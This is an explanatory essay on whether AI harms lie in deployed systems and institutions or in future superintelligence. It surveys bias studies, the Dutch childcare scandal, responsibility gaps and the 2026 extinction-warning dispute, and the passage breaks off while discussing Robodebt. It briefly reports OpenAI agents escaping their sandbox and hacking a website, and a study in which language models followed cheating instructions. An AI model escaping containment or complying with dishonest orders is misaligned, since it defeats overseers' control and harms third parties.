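# Whether AI harms lie mainly in deployed systems and institutions or in future superintelligence

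## What the dispute is about and how it arose

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) and people who study its effects disagree about where its harms mainly lie. Some point to systems that armies, police forces, employers and schools already use, and to the institutions that decide to use them. Others think the most serious danger would come from future machines so much more capable than people that nobody could control them. Both worries are old, but they became a public quarrel in 2023. The quarrel intensified again in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the technology could kill everyone.

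Much of the argument depends on four terms. A *deployed system* is an AI or automated decision system already used on real people or in real operations, such as a program that sorts job applications or a chatbot that helps write an intelligence report. *Superintelligence* means a machine far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A program that outdid every mathematician but could not plan a military campaign or run a company would not qualify.

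*Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This strict definition causes confusion. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. She said Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could. By that standard, a war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would probably not count.

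*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. The definition does not specify which people, and this matters a lot when a system's owners and the people it affects want different things.

### Four questions inside one

The question "Where do AI harms mainly lie?" combines four questions, and the dispute is heated partly because people are answering different ones.

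Investigators can establish which harms have already occurred, at least in principle, by going through court files, audits and casualty lists. Asking which harms to expect calls for a forecast, which existing records can't settle. A person can give very different answers to the two questions without contradiction. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, considers the current risks low but puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at about one in ten.

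An AI harm can be blamed on the machine or on the institutions that built and used it. Suppose police arrest the wrong person after a face-recognition program returns a false match. The program made the error, but an officer trusted it, and the department bought it without requiring anyone to check its matches. A machine takeover would be ambiguous in the same way, since some company would have had to build the machine and may well have rushed.

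The answers to the other questions do not settle where effort should go. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might still spend the next dollar on preventing it, because so few people work on it. Another person might think extinction likely but pay for audits of welfare software instead, having decided that no available research would help prevent it.

### From Wiener to the letters of 2023

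The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control systems), raised the problem of controlling machines in the journal *Science* in 1960. He argued that because machines act much faster than people, a machine could finish carrying out a badly chosen instruction before its operators understood what was happening. Operators therefore had to be sure, in his view, that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted.

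Five years later the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these ideas in his book *Superintelligence*, which gave a much fuller argument for why such a machine might take power from its makers.

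Meanwhile, other researchers were testing products already on sale. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using a set of faces balanced by sex and skin tone. Each program got at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men wrong, but the worst got 34.7% of the darker-skinned women wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru could count a program's errors, while Wiener and Good had reasoned about machines that nobody could yet examine, and the two literatures have differed in method in this way ever since.

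In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The title comes from their description of such a model as a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They warned of the models' financial and environmental costs and of their tendency to promote racism, as Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) recounts. In Time's summary, they blamed the biases on a choice to put speed before safety. Gebru had already lost her post as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team after refusing to take her name off the paper. She says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned.

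The two lines of work came into open conflict in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper Luke Thorburn co-wrote. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support, which displeased Bender, Gebru and their co-authors. Within days they replied that they agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking machine-made media, but that it focused on imagined future minds and neglected exploited workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that harm follows from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems.

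That May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of the major AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that listed "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) wrote that the world's "pitiful" commitments on pandemics and nuclear war are a poor baseline.

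### The dispute of September 2026

By the time the argument returned, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment in which engineers test them, and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, names that incident as one reason the next warning spread so far.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 150 million views in two days. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), Coxon had been at Anthropic for roughly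 four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain by talking up the company's value.

Hubinger backed Coxon overnight, writing that Coxon was correct about what the staff believed and that his own estimate was above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. A senior Pentagon official dismissed it all as a "doom loop".

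All of this is good evidence of what the builders of AI believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. The first critics attacked this weakness. Forlini complained that Coxon had produced no documents, named no project that anyone could shut down and proposed no law. Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and he did not explain in his post how he reached it.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, made the same distinction at greater length on 10 September, after Coxon had appeared on television with Cooper. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, defended Coxon against personal smears and valued his testimony about the mood inside the labs. But he saw less reason to think that people at these companies understand how the world works outside their own technical field. He argued that even if a machine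 were superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it would get from there to killing everyone, and he had never seen anyone do so with care.

Marcus also complained that every claim that AI will kill us all brings in billions more from investors, and that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading companies richer and dangerously powerful. He asserts this link without measuring it, and investors had other reasons to buy. In his full headline, Marcus denies that AI will kill everyone *by 2030*, while Hubinger put the chance at more than one in ten over ten years, so they could both be right.

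On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed him, according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs, which rarely agree, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On Monday 14 September Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, announced that he too had left and said that time to avoid the worst might be running out. The same day an OpenAI researcher warned of a "runaway industrialization" that could make the Earth uninhabitable, according to Wright (2026), in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*. But by 16 September the industry had split over whether to coordinate a slowdown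 at all, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

Critics on the left thought the executives' conversion made matters worse. In The Intercept on 14 September, Lennard declined to guess whether the executives were sincere, but argued that either way, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that everyone already knows about. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines at the time. This is the *distraction claim*, the idea that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms. Coxon's forfeited shares don't refute the claim, because even a sincere warning can distract, and suspicious timing doesn't prove it. Researchers have tested it in survey experiments since 2023.

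Branko Marcetic took a different view in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here*, published in Jacobin on 24 September 2026. He accepted that a future superintelligence was worth worrying about, then described an incident that CNN had first reported the week before. In the spring, an analyst at a US special operations command had used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons program. US forces mobilized to board the ship, and military planes had already taken off when officials looked into the report and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said that AI had "almost started a war". Marcetic attributed the danger to people trusting error-ridden software too much, not to the software's intelligence.

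Gebru's reply came last and was the harshest about motives. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, interviewed her on 1 October, two days after President Trump and the leading AI executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Gebru said that the companies were presenting "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and superintelligent, and were lobbying to police themselves and so avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules that should restrain it.

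In November Gebru told Duran how she read the warnings: if we, the good guys, control the machine god, it will bring utopia, but if anyone else does, it will bring an apocalypse. She tied this rhetoric to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public, and added that they were now using it as an excuse *not* to sell. Her explanation is hard to test because it covers both outcomes. Her point about voluntary standards is still valid without it, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise need not answer to a court.

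### Two camps, or a caricature of two camps

Nine months after the pause letter, Thorburn and his co-authors warned in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* against sorting these people into two camps. In the stereotypes they described, "ethics" people care about bias, labor and power, think the problems are social and consider the excitement about AI unjustified, while "alignment" people care about extinction, think the problems are technical and think the excitement is justified. They argued that the usual labels also mislead. Calling discrimination a "near-term" issue makes those who study it sound short-sighted, though discrimination will be around for a long time, and reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased system is safe for the people it hurts.

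Thorburn and his co-authors found one real and large difference between the two sides: how likely they think AI is to escape control. One side expects that developers will sooner or later be able to build agents that nobody can control, while the other considers this negligibly likely, or impossible, for the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to others about urgency, money and regulation, and to doubts about whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Otherwise, the researchers found plenty of common ground. Both sides blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both think technology companies seldom take their responsibilities seriously. The researchers also concede to the critics that talk of existential risk helps AI companies recruit, attract investment and shape regulation, whether or not the risk is real.

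The paper relies on its authors' interpretation of the debate, and readers cannot check all of it because they withheld some references to protect individuals. Still, the events of 2026 support that interpretation fairly well. Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive one day but calls the extinction scenarios absurd. Marcetic accepts the worry about rogue agents but wants to talk about the Pentagon. Coxon, who is not one of the "ethics" people, complained about the conduct of two companies.

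The arguments fit better into three views. The *present-harm view* is that AI's main harms come from deployed systems and the institutions that build and use them. The *superintelligence view* is that the largest expected harm (counting both size and probability) comes from future machines that people cannot control. The *gradual-harm view*, for which the other two leave little room, is that present harms could accumulate into a catastrophe without any sudden takeover. The case of the chatbot's nonexistent cargo suggests how that might happen. A deployed system made an ordinary mistake, people believed it, and two nuclear powers came closer to a fight.

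## The case that the main harms come from systems already in use

People who hold the present-harm view usually argue from particular cases. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters, after a program had searched 49 million photographs and matched his driver's license photo to footage of another person's theft. The detectives did not acknowledge the error until Williams held a print of the footage next to his face. In February 2023, after another false match, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a car theft and held her for eleven hours, although she was eight months pregnant and the thief in the video visibly was not.

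In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna contrast these arrests with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that machines will kill us all. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think such numbers come from fantasy, and they call the talk of p(doom) "a ruse" that leaves people too distracted to see present harm.

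The harm from systems already in use falls mostly on people with little power to refuse it. Bender and Hanna list programs that help set bail, approve loans, screen résumés and allocate benefits. A defendant can't switch courts to avoid such a program the way a shopper can switch stores over bad recommendations. Most known false matches in face recognition have involved Black people.

The present-harm view also holds that these harms are preventable, because each follows from a decision that a firm or agency made and could reverse. In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Gebru mocked talk of AI models that "went rogue" by asking, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so flimsily, not whether it was sentient. The comparison fits a face-recognition program very well. An AI agent fits it less well because it may find a route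 to its goal that its builders never planned, though that hardly excuses them.

Müller and Spielkamp make a related complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. They argue that once everyone assumes superintelligence is coming, people discuss only how to align it, and no longer whether to build it, who should build it or under what constraints. They say they take long-term risks seriously, and they want governments to assess a system's effects on basic rights and to give the people affected a say.

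Supporters of this view often conflate two versions of it. In one, deployed systems do harm because they don't work. Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term that covers very different kinds of automation, so that a chatbot's fluent prose makes a program for scoring benefit claims look clever too. In the other version, systems do harm because institutions use them on people who cannot see, question or escape the result. AI has become far more capable since Bender and Hanna finished their book in late 2024, which weakens the first version but not the second. Perfectly accurate face recognition would not have led to Williams being jailed, for example, but it would make dissidents easier to track.

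### How a system comes to treat people unjustly

Most of these systems learn from records, so problems can start with whom the records cover and how institutions treated those people. In an August 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Gebru said that the internet, from which chatbots learn, "represents hegemonic views", and called Wikipedia overwhelmingly Western and male. Even complete records can be misleading. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that a person's number of previous offences partly reflects past bias in policing.

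Designers choose a target, the quantity that a program will predict. They usually care about something that nobody has recorded, such as merit or need, so they use a recorded substitute, such as past promotions or past spending. If the substitute measures merit or need less well for one group, the program will be unfair to that group even when it predicts the substitute accurately.

More data may not improve a program's predictions of crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) examines programs that predict arrests as a substitute for crimes, which nobody can observe directly. Adding data on where people live can improve such a program's predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crimes, because police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily.

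A program can still discriminate by race or religion after both are deleted from its data, because other variables can stand in for them. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a program that decides on work visas. If the data omit applicants' religion but include their country of origin, the country is still a good indication of religion. They suggest asking whether the same applicant would have got the visa had she been Christian. To answer, an analyst needs a model of what causes what, and several such models usually fit the same data.

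Finally, an institution may use the system on people unlike those its makers tested it on, or its makers may have tested it badly. Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that her field is "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that developers skip basics such as keeping test data apart from training data. A program tested on its own training data can score well and still fail on new cases. A 2021 study by Wong and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* shows how poorly a system can perform in use. They checked a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the patients of one Michigan hospital system and found that it missed 67% of the cases.

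### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known study of a badly chosen target concerns American health care. Hospitals run programs that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and because places are limited, they buy software to score patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely examine this software, but Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan obtained one product's inputs and scores, along with what later happened to the patients, for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

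The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the next year. Anyone who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became a candidate for extra help. The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been equally ill.

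Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm scored patients by their predicted cost, and Black patients had cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care. It therefore scored them as if they were healthier. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out, so a check of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

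The researchers then simulated a fairer allocation, moving places from healthier white patients to sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients getting extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation assumes that the hospital already knows how ill everybody is, which real software has to predict, so this rise doesn't show what a working fix would achieve. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the patients ranked highest by a model that predicted cost were 14.1% Black. A model that predicted chronic conditions raised this to 26.7%, still far short of the simulation's 46.5%.

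Obermeyer and his colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with equal scores, from 48,772 to 7,758. That is an 84% reduction, as Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports, though Chicago Booth reports 86%.

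The fix required only a different column of data, so the case strongly supports the claim that firms could change what they do. However, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers studied one algorithm at one medical center. They also measured scores and did not follow patients to see whether anyone got better care.

### Why fairness measures conflict

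Even with a better target, people can disagree about whether a system is fair, because sensible definitions of fairness can conflict. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk but only 23.5% of the white ones. These figures were correct, but so were those of the program's maker, which replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups because roughly six in ten high scorers of either race did reoffend.

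The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Her argument uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who will reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who will reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of future reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
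- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who will *not* reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

One equation ties them together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

To see why, take a group of N people, of whom Np will reoffend. The program flags Np(1 − FNR) of these. For each correct flag there are, on average, (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the program wrongly flags Np(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV people. Dividing this by the N(1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false-positive rate, and N cancels out.

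Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, but that the base rate is 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The program flags 350 of them and about 233 of the 500 who won't, a false-positive rate of about 47%. In the second group, it flags 210 of the 300 who will reoffend and 140 of the 700 who won't, a false-positive rate of 20%. A person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both.

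If engineers equalize the false-positive rates between the groups, the positive predictive value or the false-negative rate has to differ, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. A human judge who sorted defendants into high and low risk would face the same arithmetic, so this isn't an argument against computers in particular. But somebody has to decide which error matters more, and proponents of the present-harm view have a good case that it shouldn't be the software's vendor. The base rates may also be unreliable, because courts know who was rearrested, not who reoffended, and police may arrest one group more readily.

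### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of many parents' childcare costs in advance and checks their claims afterwards. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the administration still held records of 1.4 million people's second nationality. In December 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

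Officials and the law largely determined what happened after a high score. The administration could demand back a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and many families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused a normal repayment plan to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The cabinet resigned the following month.

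Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied for redress, and the government had recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. In October 2021 Statistics Netherlands reported that the authorities had placed 1,115 children of victims in care between 2015 and 2020. Many people blamed the scandal for these removals, but a later study by the same office did not find that the affected families faced child-protection measures more often than similar families outside the scandal.

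The official totals include everyone the benefits system wronged and do not show how many of them the model had flagged. Many became victims when fraud teams investigated all the clients of a childcare agency together. The scandal is therefore excellent evidence that institutions ruin people with the help of automated systems, but weaker evidence that AI was the main cause. The same is true of Robodebt in Australia, where the government calculated welfare debts by simple averaging.

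Amsterdam tried to learn from the scandal, as Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* reported in June 2025. The city built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, consulted outside experts and corrected an early bias against people without Dutch nationality. In a live trial, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it did no better than caseworkers. The city did act on the test results and drop the model, but the outcome is discouraging for people who think careful engineering will solve the problem.

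### Face recognition and hiring since 2025

Some famous findings are now out of date. IBM's product performed worst in *Gender Shades*, but when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested it for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by half, to about 17%. Microsoft's had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. Amazon's product, which *Gender Shades* had not tested, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. Bad publicity seems to have led the companies that received it to improve their products.

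Facial recognition still makes more errors for some groups than for others. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the program police use to search their national database of faces. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white faces, 4.0% of Asian faces and 5.5% of Black faces. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. Police chiefs already knew of a bias and had raised the threshold for a match. According to *The Guardian*, they lowered it again after forces complained that the share of searches giving a possible lead had dropped from 56% to 14%. The police could have reduced these errors without new technology by keeping the higher threshold, but they preferred to have more leads.

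In Detroit, Williams settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and a rule that police may not arrest anyone on a face-recognition match alone. The rule does not apply to other cities. In March 2026 the broadcaster WDAY reported that a Tennessee woman had spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link her to a bank fraud. Her bank records showed that she had been at home in Tennessee.

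In hiring, the main American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that use Workday's software and got none. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, but did not rule that anyone had suffered discrimination. Workday said in a court filing that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications with its tools in the period at issue. In January 2026 two other applicants sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, arguing that job seekers have the same right to see and correct their scores as they have with credit reports.

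Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported on the city's enforcement of the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. The present-harm view holds that institutions can be made to change. They have changed where somebody sued, published findings or checked compliance, but a law does much less when nobody checks whether it is followed.

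### Are human deciders any better?

The real alternative to these systems is often a tired official or a prejudiced manager, rather than the ideal used for comparison in every case so far. For a study published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested a program on New York City bail records. They estimated that using it in place of the judges' decisions could have reduced the number of defendants jailed by up to 42% with no rise in crime, and also reduced racial disparities. This was a simulation on past cases, and nobody knows how judges would have used the program's advice.

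Mullainathan, who was one of Kleinberg's co-authors and also helped expose the health algorithm, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Both studies support that. The researchers could change the health algorithm's target and rescore millions of patients, but nobody can change how a whole country's doctors make decisions in the same way.

Still, the comparison of human with machine overlooks that a prejudiced manager affects one office, whereas a single vendor's error can harm the same applicant at many employers. It also overlooks that institutions mostly use the machine to advise a person. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job candidates. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it in about 90% of cases.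 The objection therefore defeats a blanket rejection of automated decisions, which few people defend, but not the demand that institutions test a system against the people it would replace before they use it.

### Documented harm and the largest harm

The other objection is that the best-documented harms may not be the largest. Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probabilities people give for future AI disasters are personal judgments, unlike the frequencies of coin tosses. Multiplying even a 1% chance by endless future generations lets such a guess outweigh any violation of rights today.

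Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a similar argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, replying to the extinction statement of May 2023. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a Google vice president whose blog post was the first that Bender and Hanna criticized on their podcast, so people who disagree on other matters share the present-harm view. Richards and colleagues compared the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because hell would be infinitely bad. By that reasoning, an infinite harm outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, but nobody sets priorities that way. They noted that an asteroid could also end humanity, yet governments spend little on preventing that. They wanted some research on extinction to continue but did not want to make it a global priority.

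This reply works against arguments that rely on tiny probabilities and infinite stakes, but not against Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten. At those odds the danger would be enormous even counting only people alive today. The conclusion Richards and his co-authors reach depends on their judgment that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely". If they were wrong, rogue AI could be the largest danger even if every finding about Detroit, Amsterdam and the health algorithm were correct.

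## How responsibility for automated decisions gets lost

The present-harm view traces each harm to a decision that a firm or agency could have made differently, but it is often hard to work out who made that decision. After the Dutch childcare scandal, the parliamentary committee blamed so many institutions that there was nobody in particular to dismiss or prosecute. Researchers have described four ways responsibility gets lost, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

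### Many hands, gaps and crumple zones

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about the problem of *many hands* in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that between 1985 and 1987 gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients, several of whom died. A programmer had left errors in the software, engineers had removed the hardware locks that would have caught them, managers had not tested the machine properly, and the company at first refused to believe the hospitals' reports. Each contributed, but no single contribution seems large enough to account for the deaths.

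In 2004, Andreas Matthias used the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine does harm but no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible. On his account, people deserve blame only if they could have known what would happen and could have controlled it. If a machine keeps learning after it is sold, neither its maker nor its owner can predict what it will do, because that depends on experience it has not had yet. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame either of them if the machine then injured somebody.

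The argument is weakest on the first condition. A company that fails to foresee a particular accident may still know that it is selling something unpredictable, and people usually blame those who take such risks with other people's safety. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computing, argued in 2015 that a gap in responsibility will appear only if people choose arrangements that leave one.

Real cases also tend to involve more human choice than the theory assumes. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow discussed a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians. *The New York Times* had described the drone as fully autonomous, but Sparrow wasn't convinced, because somebody had decided that it would attack gas tanks, picked the gas station and launched it. Sparrow wants a ban on autonomous weapons, so he has no obvious reason to play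 down how autonomous they are.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. It refers to a person, usually the nearest operator, who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A death in Arizona shows how responsibility for automated decisions can get lost. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone.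 Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She failed at her job, but people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

That weakness is the fourth mechanism, *over-reliance* on machine output. An institution relies on a person to check a machine, but the person gradually stops checking. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research that found what the researchers call "cognitive surrender": people using language models spend less and less time examining the answers, and go along with the model even when they know it is wrong. A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's ordinary replies made people more confident but no closer to the truth.

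In the problem of many hands, many people are at fault, but the blame is spread too thinly to have any effect. In a true responsibility gap, nobody is at fault. In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on one person who had little power. Over-reliance on automation is different because it helps cause the harm. It also creates a moral crumple zone, since the person who stopped checking is the easiest to blame. Naming one accountable official in advance should help with the problem of many hands. The most popular remedy is to put a human reviewer "in the loop", but this can give an institution somebody to blame without improving its decisions.

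### How delegation affects honesty

Handing a task to a machine may also make people behave worse. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 people, published in *Nature* in September 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and higher reports earned more money. The researchers knew the real result, so they could tell who lied.

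Some participants reported the numbers themselves. Others had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it:

- With rules, participants stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll. A cheat had to specify, for example, that a one should become a six.
- With training examples, they chose which set of past reports the machine would learn from. Some sets were honest and others were not.
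- With goals, they set a dial somewhere between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit.

About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Among people who had a machine report for them, the share fell to about 75% when they gave it rules, roughly half when they gave it training examples, and 12 to 16% when they gave it goals. Köbis and his colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without telling it or spelling it out, since someone can turn a dial toward profit without typing a false number.

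The researchers also had participants write instructions for agents, some human and some language models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the human agents complied in about 25 to 40% of cases and the models in about 60 to 95%. A manager who gives an employee a dishonest order risks a refusal, and automation can remove that risk. Explicit warnings against cheating made the models comply less often and worked best when they forbade cheating in the specific task.

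The experiment's stakes were small, the only victims were the experimenters, and newer models may refuse more often. The dial may also have encouraged cheating, because experimenters who offer a profit setting seem to present it as acceptable. Still, people usually direct AI agents by giving them goals, the method that produced the most dishonesty.

### Robodebt

Governments can set goals too. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, then Australia's minister for social services, said that the public wanted a "strong welfare cop on the beat". His officials, who were looking for savings, proposed a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, traced the scheme's history in a July 2023 report.

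Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so the government would tell her that she had been overpaid and owed it money. The method works for people whose earnings never change, but few of them need benefits for part of a year.

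People who received a letter had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, but by late 2016 the system was starting about 20,000 a week.

The commission found that one official after another could have stopped this:

- Before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law. A briefing told Morrison that the plan would need new legislation.
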